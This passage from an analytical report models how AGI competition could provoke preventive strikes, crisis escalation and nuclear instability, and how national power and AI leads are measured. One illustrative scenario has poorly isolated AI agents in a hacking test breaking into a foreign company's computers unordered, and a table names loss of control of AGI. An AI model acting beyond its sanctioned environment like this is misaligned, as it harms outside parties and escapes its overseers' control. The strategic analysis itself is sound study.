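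Resilience undermines MAIM, which depends on projects remaining vulnerable, and partial resilience may be worse than none. In the arming example, hardening that cuts the effectiveness of a strike from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the chance of an attack from 25 to 50 per cent, because the target arms more often and the attacker has to carry out a less effective threat more often to restrain it. Once effectiveness falls below 0.2, the attacker no longer attacks, but the target is certain to arm. A policymaker who fears war more than AGI would want to harden projects to that point, while one who fears an uncontrolled AI system more might prefer to leave them exposed.

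In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make the strategic situation more stable, an argument she calls racing towards clarity. If the technology proves disappointing, beliefs fall and the motive for attack disappears. But clarity, like inspections, could also raise the belief from 0.3 to almost 1 and prompt a strike.

### Can a leader promise restraint?

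The leading state could also reassure its rival about how it would use its power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might commit not to "trample" other countries, meaning not to use an AI advantage to threaten their survival. The order of events makes this difficult. The United States sends a signal first, its rival then decides whether to attack, and only later would the United States gain a decisive advantage and choose how to use it. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to be restrained until the danger of attack had passed.

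Spending money to prove good intentions may achieve nothing. Suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 30 to any American government, and that an aggressive one also expects to gain 50 from dominating its rival later. A restrained government would pay up to 30 for a convincing signal, but an aggressive one would pay up to 80. The rival therefore learns nothing from any payment a restrained government would be willing to make, because an aggressive one would make it too.

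A more promising approach is what political scientists call tying hands, in which a government faces a penalty only if it breaks its promise. The penalty has to exceed what an aggressive government would gain by breaking the promise, so in the example a penalty of 20 fails and one of 51 works. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties could be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit from it. Foreign governments would have little left to threaten a dominant state with. Patell and Guest call this difficulty the power shift problem.

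They also describe a "type shift" problem, which arises because governments change. Suppose the rival is certain that the present administration is peaceful but sees a 30 per cent chance that an aggressive one will be in office when AGI arrives. No evidence about current intentions can reduce that 30 per cent. Power might also change the intentions of leaders who were sincere when they made the promise.

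Both problems are less severe if the United States can make trampling physically difficult, because the commitment then depends less on who is in power. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. Their more practical options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to prevent models from acquiring certain capabilities. Some of the strongest options depend on technology that does not yet exist.

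Reassurance is easier when the rival is already unsure that it faces a threat. Suppose it sees a 75 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and an 80 per cent chance that it would then abuse it. The overall probability of abuse is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is high enough to justify the strike in the first example. A signal that cuts the second estimate to 60 per cent lowers the overall probability to 0.45, and the strike is no longer justified. The United States may also need to show restraint only until the rival catches up. A modest signal could therefore prevent an attack, even though it would fail against a rival that was certain that the United States would gain the advantage and abuse it.

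Companies complicate any such promise because they, not the government, are building the most powerful American systems. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival that thinks this way may not believe that a company acted alone.

### Deterring an attacker nobody can identify

Threats of retaliation deter sabotage only if the victim can tell who was responsible. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, 2020) models several potential attackers and a defender who wants to punish only the guilty party but has imperfect evidence about who attacked. In the model, aggression by one attacker encourages the others because it draws suspicion away from them.

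Suppose there are two suspects, A and B, and the evidence points to the right one 70 per cent of the time. The defender retaliates only if it is at least 65 per cent sure. If A and B are equally likely to attack, evidence against either is enough for retaliation. If A becomes three times as likely to attack as B, evidence against B leaves the defender only 44 per cent sure that B is guilty. B can now attack without fear of retaliation, even though neither its own behaviour nor the quality of the evidence has changed.

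Better evidence can weaken deterrence. Suppose an investigation always leaves the defender 70 per cent sure of the culprit, which is enough for it to retaliate. A more thorough investigation leaves it 95 per cent sure half the time and 45 per cent sure the other half. The defender's judgements are now better on average, but if it does not retaliate when only 45 per cent sure, a guilty attacker escapes retaliation about a third of the time. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky found that deterrence does improve when there are fewer false alarms, and when the defender can commit in advance to a retaliation policy. The best policy does not always call for more retaliation after every kind of evidence, because some evidence is too weak to justify the risk of punishing the wrong state.

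AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, are another suspect when an attack occurs, and they may act without any government's involvement. If a developer tests its agents' hacking skills without properly isolating the test, the agents might break into a foreign company's computers even though nobody at the developer intended an attack.

The victim could not tell from the intrusion that no government had ordered it. Suppose a state is 90 per cent sure that an attack on its AI programme came from a rival country, but thinks there is an even chance that an agent there acted without orders. It can then be only 45 per cent sure that the rival government ordered the attack, below the 65 per cent that the defender in the example required. A government that wanted to sabotage a competitor could exploit this doubt. A developer could try to calm the victim by immediately admitting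 to an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would want its developers to say the same.

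## Modelling first-strike pressure and crisis escalation

A preemptive attack, unlike a preventive war, does not require a shift in power. Two equally strong states whose strength will never change can still fight if each thinks the other is about to strike and striking first gives an advantage. Concessions can ease the fear of decline, but they do little to reassure a leader who has just received a missile warning. Fear of decline can also lead to preemption. If a declining state has a reason to attack now, its rising rival has to expect that attack and may strike first, even though its position would improve if it waited.

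### Schelling's game of mutual fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether fear of a surprise attack could lead two rational players to attack each other when neither wanted to fight. He compared them to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot in case the other is about to.

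A simple version of the game gives each state these costs:

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0 | L |
| State strikes | s | m |

If the state thinks its rival will strike with probability p, its expected loss is pL if it waits and (1 − p)s + pm if it strikes. Striking is better when p is above s/(s + L − m). With the illustrative values s = 10, L = 80 and m = 60, this threshold is 10/30, or 0.33. If new weapons reduce m, the loss from a mutual strike, to 40, the threshold falls to 0.20. A rising state that sees a 25 per cent chance of a preventive attack would then strike, whereas it would have waited when m was 60.

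Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains the rule as a comparison of two mistakes. Here s is the loss from attacking a rival that would have waited, and L − m is the loss from waiting for one that attacks.

Small fears do not multiply in Schelling's game, although he expected them to as each side worried about the other's worries. Suppose both sides know that A has a 30 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, perhaps through a false alarm, and that B would never do so. If B's threshold for striking first is a 33 per cent chance of such a mistake, B waits and the chance of war stays at 30 per cent. If A's chance of a mistake rises to 35 per cent, B strikes, A expects this and strikes too, and war is certain. A quiet crisis is therefore poor evidence of safety, because the risk can grow without changing either side's behaviour until it crosses the threshold. This result depends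 on both sides knowing the size of the risk. When states keep their motives private, as in Baliga and Sjöström's models, fear can spread gradually.

A state can gain by making its own surprise attack less effective, for example by helping its rival build a better warning system. If this raises A's loss when it strikes alone from 10 to 40 and lowers B's loss when it is struck by surprise from 80 to 70, A's threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.67 and B's from 0.33 to 0.5, so both are safer. Schelling compares the two states to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault, and says that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

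### Competing in risk

States can also use the danger of war to win a dispute. Schelling defines brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. If two people are in a boat, one person's threat to sink it is hard to believe, but rocking it is convincing because it might tip over. Similarly, a state could send troops into a disputed area, where an accident or a local commander's decision might start a war that neither government wants.

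The pressure grows with time. A 1 per cent risk of disaster each week compounds to about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year. If the risk is too large, disaster may come before the rival has had time to comply, which defeats the purpose of creating the risk.

Robert Powell turned this idea into formal models of nuclear crises. States take turns to raise the shared risk or back down, and a state's resolve is the largest risk it will accept to prevail. Suppose that a disputed territory is worth 20 to A and 10 to B, that backing down is worth 0, and that nuclear war is worth −200 to each. A will accept a risk of up to 20/220, or 9 per cent, and B only 10/210, or 5 per cent. If both know these limits, B backs down at once and neither runs any risk. Crises are dangerous when each side is unsure of the other's limit and hopes it is lower than its own.

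Military strength affects this calculation only if it changes how much damage nuclear war would do. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares pre-nuclear conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and nuclear crises to auctions in which states bid by accepting risk. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

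The auction can still shift before either side can disarm the other completely. Suppose a different territory is worth 8 to A and still worth 10 to B. If each side would lose 200 in a nuclear war, A will accept only a 4 per cent risk of war, and B wins. If AI-guided defences cut A's expected loss to 50, A will accept a 14 per cent risk and win, although B values the territory more and can still devastate A's cities. Fearon expects B to respond by improving its forces, which would restore the old balance if B acted quickly enough.

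Some wars begin when both sides make commitments they cannot take back. Baliga and Sjöström describe a game in which states can try to seize more than their current share of a prize, for instance by occupying land. If only one state succeeds, the other gives way unless the demand is too large. If both succeed, they fight. In an illustrative case, two equally strong states each hold half of a prize worth 1. Each attempt succeeds half the time and has a political cost, known only to the state making it, that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

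| Cost of war to each state | Chance that each state tries | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 0.4 | 18 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| 0.5 | 22 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| 3 | 14 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

Higher expected losses from war at first encourage land grabs, because the victim will concede more to avoid fighting. Once the victim would concede everything, raising those losses further can only deter land grabs. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), which contains the full version of this model, likewise finds that the chance of conflict does not simply fall as the losses from it rise. It also finds that the contest becomes a game of mutual fear when those losses are small and moving first brings a large advantage. In a crisis, a show of toughness may make a land-grabber back down but could provoke a frightened state to attack.

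### When more weapons help

Chassang and Padró i Miquel separate two motives for attack. The predatory motive is what a state could gain by attacking a peaceful rival, and the preemptive motive is the loss it could avoid by not being the victim of a surprise attack. If both sides know exactly how much peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, because each state can count on the other to stay peaceful as long as neither would gain from an unprovoked attack.

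That confidence disappears if the two governments' assessments of the situation differ even slightly. A government whose assessment puts it at the point of switching from peace to attack has to treat its rival as about equally likely to attack or wait. Peace between equals therefore survives only if a state would still wait when it thought the chance of an attack was 50%. In Schelling's game, this means a threshold above 0.5, or s greater than L − m. Both earlier examples, with thresholds of 0.33 and 0.20, fail this test.

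More weapons raise every cost in the game, but not equally. These illustrative arsenals show how peace can become less secure and then more secure again:

| Arsenals on both sides | s | m | L | Threshold | Does peace survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 15 | 20 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Medium, vulnerable to surprise | 20 | 60 | 100 | 0.33 | No |
| Large, able to survive a strike | 90 | 95 | 110 | 0.86 | Yes |

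Weapons that mainly make surprise attacks more harmful increase L − m, which makes both sides more nervous. Weapons that survive to retaliate increase s, which gives both sides more reason to wait. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that nuclear arsenals large enough to guarantee destruction deter war, while less destructive weapons such as automatic rifles may encourage it. They warn in particular about disruptive technologies that hurt the victim of a first strike much more than the attacker. An AI tool for disabling air defences or communications in the first minutes of a war would probably fit that description.

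Unequal strength can reduce the fear of surprise. Between unequal states, peace survives if the product of their two values of s is greater than the product of their two values of L − m. Two equal states with s = 10 and L − m = 20 fail this test, since 100 is less than 400. But if one state is much stronger, it might have s = 5 and L − m = 4, because a surprise attack would do it little harm. Its weak rival might have s = 60 and L − m = 10, because it would lose badly whoever attacked first. The products are then 300 and 40, so peace survives. The weak state still needs enough weapons to inflict serious losses on an attacker. In a separate paper on defensive weapons, Chassang and Padró i Miquel warn that defences acquired by only one side can remove this protection by limiting the rival's ability to retaliate.

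These models take the advantage of attack or defence as given. In a 2019 paper on how the offence-defence balance scales, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that this advantage can change as both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose, for example, that a network has 20 software flaws, and that the attacker and the defender have the same chance of finding any given flaw. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

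| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 99.7 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 2 per cent |

If AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, networks could go through a very vulnerable period before becoming safer than they are now. The calculation assumes that defenders can repair every flaw they find. A military that takes months to update its command systems would stay in this vulnerable period for longer.

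### Can AI find every launcher?

A disarming nuclear strike is harder than the success rate against each launcher suggests. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. On average, five survive. At 99 per cent per launcher, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 37 per cent.

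Having more launchers protects the defender in this calculation. If it had only 20, each with a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance that none survived would be 36 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. Schelling similarly argued that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missile numbers.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because one new way of detecting launchers could expose all of them. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that such a method works and the attacker destroys every launcher, and a 10 per cent chance that it fails and each launcher has an even chance of surviving. The average launcher is still destroyed 95 per cent of the time, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 per cent to 90 per cent. Extra launchers of the same kind would hardly help. Adding a different kind that took a separate breakthrough to detect would help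 more, especially if breakthroughs are unlikely. If each of two detection methods independently has a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that both work is 4 per cent.

Even a 90 per cent chance of success might not persuade a government to attack in peacetime. If disarming the rival has a value of 50 and suffering retaliation has a value of −1,000, the expected result is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55. The expected result is positive only if the chance of success exceeds about 95 per cent. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so one that escaped could be enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

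Fearon gives other reasons, besides the lack of any rehearsal, to expect AI to fall short of this standard. A disarming strike would need thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work as planned. The target could move its launchers at random, and even a superintelligent system could not predict those movements without information it has no way of getting. A cyberattack on command networks would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. He thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder.

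Fearon also draws on Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Geist argues that combining the data from many sensors to locate every weapon at once may be computationally intractable, in which case a better computer would not solve the problem. This is a stronger objection than the difficulty of building good sensors, but it applies to finding every launcher, and a system that cannot do that could still find most of them.

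Nuclear submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and, Winter-Levy says, they are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Missile-carrying lorries are easier to find, because the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and AI is good at searching such data. His colleague Nikita Lalwani, in the same interview, points to cheap countermeasures such as netting over roads and dummy vehicles.

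The outcome then depends on whether the defender adapts in time. A country that filled the oceans with sensors would give its rivals years of warning, but one that only analysed its existing data better might give them none. One side could then be vulnerable for a time without knowing it. Fearon's argument is most convincing for large, varied arsenals whose owners react quickly, and weaker for a small force that relies on one method of hiding.

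### Why a partial advantage can be dangerous in a crisis

A state that could never disarm its rival in peacetime might still gain from striking first if it thought war was coming anyway. Suppose that absorbing a full nuclear attack would cost it 1,000. Let s be the cost of striking first if the rival was not going to attack, and m the cost if it was. Before AI, a first strike would destroy only a few launchers, so s is 900 and m is 980, and the state should strike only if it is at least 98 per cent sure of an attack. AI then lets it destroy 95 of 100 launchers on average, which cuts s to 200 and m to 700. The threshold, s/(s + 1,000 − m), falls to 200/500, or 40 per cent, although the chance of destroying all 100 launchers is still below 1 per cent.

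Fearon considers reciprocal fear in an intense crisis more likely than a planned first strike, and says that first-strike temptations can increase that fear. AI could therefore make nuclear crises more dangerous even if he is right that it will not end nuclear vulnerability. The thresholds also depend on what leaders believe, as Mueller argues about preventive attack, so a false belief in the new targeting system would lower them as much as a real improvement would.

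The state that fears a disarming strike may not be the one to fire first. If its own strike could destroy only a few of the rival's launchers, its threshold is still about 0.98, and firing early would do little to protect its people. It is more likely to disperse its weapons, prepare to launch on warning or let local commanders decide when to fire. Dispersal makes a strike less attractive. The other two measures raise the chance of a mistaken launch, and the rival, whose threshold is now 0.40, must take that chance into account.

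### Faster and automated decisions

Speed matters in these models mainly because it can remove the time to check a warning. Suppose that, in a tense crisis, a government puts the chance of attack at 10 per cent. Its warning system detects 95 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no attack. After one alarm, the government should raise its estimate to 68 per cent, well above the 0.33 threshold in the first example. Before any alarm, a policy of firing at the first one carries a 4.5 per cent chance of starting a war over a false alarm.

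A second, independent check of the same quality would cut that chance to about 0.2 per cent. If the check found nothing, the government would again put the chance of attack at only 10 per cent and would wait. Faster weapons make war more likely if they leave no time for this check, but faster analysis could fit it into the minutes available. The benefit would be lost if both checks relied on the same AI model and made the same mistakes. In calm times, when the prior chance of attack is 0.1 per cent, an identical alarm would leave the government only 2 per cent sure of an attack, so false alarms are most dangerous during a crisis.

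Brinkmanship also becomes harder to control. If automated forces created a 1 per cent risk of disaster every hour instead of every week, a government that took two days to agree on a retreat would run a 38 per cent risk in the meantime.

Automation could help a state make a threat believable. Schelling suggested that a more automatic mechanism might be less risky, because an opponent has less reason to prolong the crisis hoping the other side will back down. But this helps only if the opponent can still back down itself. In the land-grab game with a war cost of 0.4, suppose automation raises the chance that an attempted commitment succeeds from 50 to 90 per cent on both sides. Each state then attempts commitment more often, both are more likely to end up committed, and the chance of war rises from 0.8 per cent to 6 per cent.

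There is little direct evidence on how officials would behave. *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games that CSIS, a Washington research organisation, ran in 2023 with 29 players, each of whom had at least ten years of national security experience. Half of the design compared players who knew how far their nuclear-armed rival had adopted AI with players who did not. Knowing this made no statistically significant difference to how players first responded to the crisis, though with so few players, only a large effect would have been detectable. People made every decision in these games, whereas language models made the decisions in some later simulations.

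The players' discussions are more informative about automation. They wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, but some worried that the rival's automated warning system might misclassify this as preparation for war. CSIS also warns that attacking a rival's sensors and networks could blind the rival and trigger an automated nuclear response. A military planner would usually consider such an attack limited because it kills few people. In Schelling's game, it could make the rival think a full strike was more likely, while destroying the equipment the rival needed to check.

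Forces that can survive an attack reduce the need to act quickly. If a government loses no more by waiting for a strike than by striking at the same time, L equals m and the threshold is 1, so it has no reason to fire on a warning, however fast its computers are. Schelling's 1960 magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". Submarines give the largest nuclear powers such forces, as long as the submarines stay hidden and can still receive orders after an attack.

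## Measuring power and the speed of an AI-driven shift

The bargaining models take a state's chance of winning a war as given, so an analyst applying them has to estimate it. For a model of preventive war, the analyst also has to estimate how fast that chance is changing. Researchers have traditionally estimated power by counting people, soldiers, steel and energy, none of which reveals much about AI. Newer measures track AI progress closely but do not show who would win a war.

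### The standard index of power

Most statistical studies of war measure state power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). *Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system* (2014) describes it as the most common measure of state power in international relations. The index comes from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer founded at the University of Michigan in 1963. It is the average of a state's shares of six world totals. The table shows the calculation for two states, using illustrative figures.

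| Share of the world total | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 20 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Urban population | 15 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Iron and steel production | 50 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Energy consumption | 25 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Military spending | 12 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Military personnel | 10 per cent | 6 per cent |
| CINC score (average) | 22 per cent | 12.2 per cent |

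A's capability ratio is its share of the combined score, 22/34.2, or 0.64. Researchers often use this ratio as A's chance of winning, although the calculation doesn't make it a probability.

Suppose B's spending on military AI now raises its share of world military spending from 38 to 44 per cent. B's score rises by one point and A's ratio falls to 0.63. The change is the same whether the money buys a decisive weapon or nothing useful. A building boom that raised A's share of steel production by six points would also add one point to A's score.

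The index has misled analysts before. The Soviet Union overtook the United States on it in the early 1970s and was still ahead in the late 1980s, shortly before it collapsed. The United States scored many times higher than North Vietnam but failed to defeat it, partly because the North was willing to bear much heavier losses. A state's score can also change when its strength has not, because each new country that enters the data reduces the shares of the others. The data are also uneven in quality. Their compilers can identify a source for 95 per cent of the energy figures, but they publish no quality ratings for military spending or personnel.

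CINC is even less suited to measuring a fast shift. The 2014 study also measures how quickly power moves between states, by adding up the size of each state's yearly change in share and dividing the total by the largest change possible. If three states hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent one year and 40, 40 and 20 per cent the next, the changes total 20 percentage points out of a possible 160, which gives a movement of 0.125. The study then takes a five-year average, so if nothing else changed in those years, this sudden shift would appear as only 0.025. An AI-driven shift would not appear at all yet, because version 6.0 of the capability data, which *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) uses to study disputes, ends in 2016.

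### Net resources and learned weights

Michael Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) argues that gross totals such as population and GDP exaggerate the power of large, poor countries. Such countries must spend most of what they produce on feeding, policing and defending their own people, and can use only the rest against a rival. Beckley therefore subtracts a country's liabilities from its assets. Where the data for this are missing, he multiplies GDP by GDP per person as a rough substitute.

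Suppose one country has 400 million people who each produce 5 units a year, and another has 50 million who each produce 20. The first country's GDP is twice as large (2,000 against 1,000), but on Beckley's measure the second is twice as powerful (20,000 against 10,000). Beckley's measure fits some famous cases better than CINC does. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, Britain defeated China, which had a much larger economy and many times the population.

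An AI boom would show up clearly on Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per capita. If population stays constant, a 10 per cent rise in GDP raises the score by 21 per cent. But a purely military breakthrough would leave the score unchanged, and GDP figures arrive too late to be useful in a crisis.

CINC and Beckley's measure both use a formula that a researcher chose in advance. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) instead trained a combination of machine-learning models to predict how past militarised disputes ended, using the data behind the capability ratio. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score gives the probabilities of a win for each side and of a stalemate. The weights can vary with circumstances, so steel might matter more in one dispute than in another, whereas CINC always gives it a sixth of the weight.

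Carroll and Kenkel found that the capability ratio was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcome of disputes, and that their own score was an order of magnitude better. Because the ratio is such a weak predictor, even a much better score could leave most of the uncertainty in place. If the ratio reduced forecasting errors by 1 per cent compared with guessing, for example, a score ten times better would reduce them by 10 per cent.

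The choice of measure also affects what researchers conclude about war. Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues using their own score and did not reproduce the original finding. With the new score, conflict was always most likely when the state with the smaller share of the benefits had most of the power, as expected if states fight to bring their share into line with their power. In 18 other studies that included power as a control, replacing the ratio with the new score usually improved the fit, both on the original data and on data held back for testing.

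A score that is already a probability is much more convenient for a modeller than a ratio. However, the disputes it is based on include threats and displays of force as well as combat, so a state can win one without fighting. The score also misses anything its data leave out, so two states with identical populations, budgets and steel industries get identical predictions even if only one has advanced AI. No past dispute shows how much that difference should count.

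### Measuring a lead in AI

An AI lead affects the chance of victory only if the leading state has a more capable system, can use it, and turns it into military or economic strength. It affects the rival's decisions only through what the rival believes about these steps and their effect on the chance of victory. Modellers often skip most of these steps by treating a technological lead as if it were a lead in power.

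The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests of AI systems into its Capabilities Index. A statistical model jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each system's ability, so analysts can compare systems that took different tests. A system that scores 60 per cent on a hard test can therefore rank above one that scores 70 per cent on an easy test. The scale has no natural zero, so a score that is 10 per cent higher does not mean a system is 10 per cent more capable. The tests mostly cover mathematics, coding and reasoning, and a high score does not guarantee that a system could plan an air campaign.

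METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. If the horizon doubles every four months, a state with a six-month lead has systems that can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival's can. If progress speeds up and the horizon doubles every two months, the same lead means tasks eight times as long. A lead in months is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the pace of progress.

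Most of METR's tasks involve software, and no opponent is trying to interfere. A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for military work. A system with a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each of five consecutive steps will complete all five only 3 per cent of the time. The method also becomes unreliable when systems can do nearly all of the tasks in the collection. If only four tasks are longer than a day, a system that can do half of such tasks has a 31 per cent chance of completing at least three and looking much better than it is. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most advanced systems, which a rival would worry about most.

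Government evaluations of AI models' hacking skills come closer to measuring something of military use. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found the largest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks, of which the best American model solved over 20 per cent more. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests hacking skills, sometimes before a model's release. But the practice networks used in such tests usually have no defenders to notice and respond to an intrusion, and breaking into a network is only the first part of a useful attack. The difference in tasks solved also doesn't measure how many months the weaker side would need to catch up.

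Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the time such models take to match the best closed ones limits how long a lead can last. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that this delay averaged about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Both estimates compare only released models. If a company uses a system internally for four months before releasing it, a three-month public lead could actually be a seven-month lead.

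The estimates also leave out computing power. A rival that stole the leader's best model could erase the lead in models overnight, but with a tenth of the leader's chips it could run only about a tenth as many copies. The companies that built a country's best systems may also refuse to let its armed forces use them.

### Turning a lead into military strength

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, explains why the inventor of a military technology often gains less from it than others do. To adopt an innovation, a state needs enough money and a military organisation flexible enough to change how it fights. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers at the end of the First World War, but the American and Japanese navies made carriers the centre of their fleets. Horowitz argues that a first mover keeps its advantage longest when an innovation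 is expensive and requires major organisational change, because few rivals can adopt it.

In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz compares AI to the combustion engine, which improved many weapons without being one itself. Rivals can copy this kind of technology quickly if the civilian economy drives its development. Reorganising an army around it is much harder. Suppose an army takes ten hours to find a target, plan a strike, get approval and carry it out, and planning takes two of those hours. AI that plans ten times faster cuts the total only to 8.2 hours, unless the army also changes the other steps.

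Some military uses of AI have already produced large gains. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, Ukraine would need about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of 6.7. The software runs on small, cheap computers and is far from the frontier of AI, so Ukraine gained this advantage without leading in AI. The advantage has not decided the war, partly because Russia is developing similar drones.

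The evidence on the most advanced models is thinner. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial AI models. These moves are good evidence that the American armed forces have access to the technology, but they do not show that AI makes those forces fight better.

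### How much is a few months' lead worth?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on conversion. Suppose a rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war, or odds of 3 to 7, and that its odds rise in proportion to its effective strength. Each month of its AI lead adds 0.5 per cent to its strength under slow conversion, 3 per cent under medium conversion and 15 per cent under fast conversion. All these numbers are illustrative. With a six-month lead and medium conversion, its strength rises by a factor of 1.03^6, or 1.19. Its odds rise from 0.43 to 0.51, and its chance of winning rises to 34 per cent.

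| AI lead | Slow conversion | Medium conversion | Fast conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 per cent | 32 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 6 months | 31 per cent | 34 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 12 months | 31 per cent | 38 per cent | 70 per cent |

Extending the lead from three months to twelve adds only about one percentage point to the chance of winning if conversion is slow. Moving from slow to fast conversion with a three-month lead adds nine points. Only a twelve-month lead with fast conversion meets Chadefaux's condition for preventive war, that the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles.

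The conversion rate matters more here because its plausible range is much wider. The fast rate in the table is 30 times the slow one, with little evidence to rule out either, while estimates of the American lead over China differ by a factor of three or four. A modeller with a limited budget would therefore learn more from studying how armies adopt AI than from measuring the gap between models more precisely. But the lead matters a great deal if conversion is fast, so the two questions cannot be separated completely.

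The table also assumes that both states need the same time to put AI to use. If the leader is six months ahead but takes 24 months to field each new system, while its rival takes 15, the rival fields a system of the same quality three months before the leader does. With medium conversion, the leader's chance of winning then falls from 30 to 28 per cent, despite its better AI.

Slow fielding also gives a rival more time to respond or bargain, and nuclear deterrence could limit the effect of even fast conversion.

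### How AGI might change national power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), in which Jacob Stokes considers American strikes on Chinese data centres, also offers a framework for the conversion problem. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could affect the balance of power between the United States and China. The table adds a possible measure for each mechanism and shows whether CINC would reflect the change.

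| Mechanism | What an analyst could measure | Would CINC register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity | Output, productivity and energy use | Partly, through energy and military spending |
| Influence over the global information environment | Which countries rely on each state's AI services | No |
| New military capabilities | Results of exercises and speed of fielding | Only their cost |
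| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | Serious incidents and the cost of containing them | Only if the damage is enormous |
| Downstream political effects | Unemployment, unrest and changes of government | No |

The last two mechanisms usefully correct models in which an AI lead can only make a state stronger. A leading country might end up weaker than its rival if it built AGI first and then lost control of it, or if its workers lost their jobs faster than its political system could cope with.

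CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The system would have to perform specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases it might not. This framework is a sensible starting point for a model, but it does not estimate the size or speed of the mechanisms it identifies. It also relies on what CNAS calls informed speculation, as any analysis of AGI's effects on power must.

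A separate RAND report addresses the economic mechanism with the concept of a decisive economic advantage, which arises when an early lead in AGI becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. A temporary head start, by contrast, does not widen the gap in percentage terms. If two equal economies follow the same growth path six months apart, the leader stays 1.5 per cent larger when both grow by 3 per cent a year, and 14 per cent larger when both grow by 30 per cent. But if the lead raises the leader's growth to 30 per cent a year while its rival grows by 20 per cent, and the two economies start equal, the leader's will be 49 per cent larger after five years. A modeller should therefore look for evidence that AI is helping the leader grow faster than its rival.

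The United States and China may not be pursuing the same goal. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley. If China concentrated on deploying less capable systems, it could trail on every index of AI capability and still convert its technology into power faster. *National Power After AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, calls for timely diagnosis of changes in how states produce power and warns against investing in military strength alone.

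### What the rival believes

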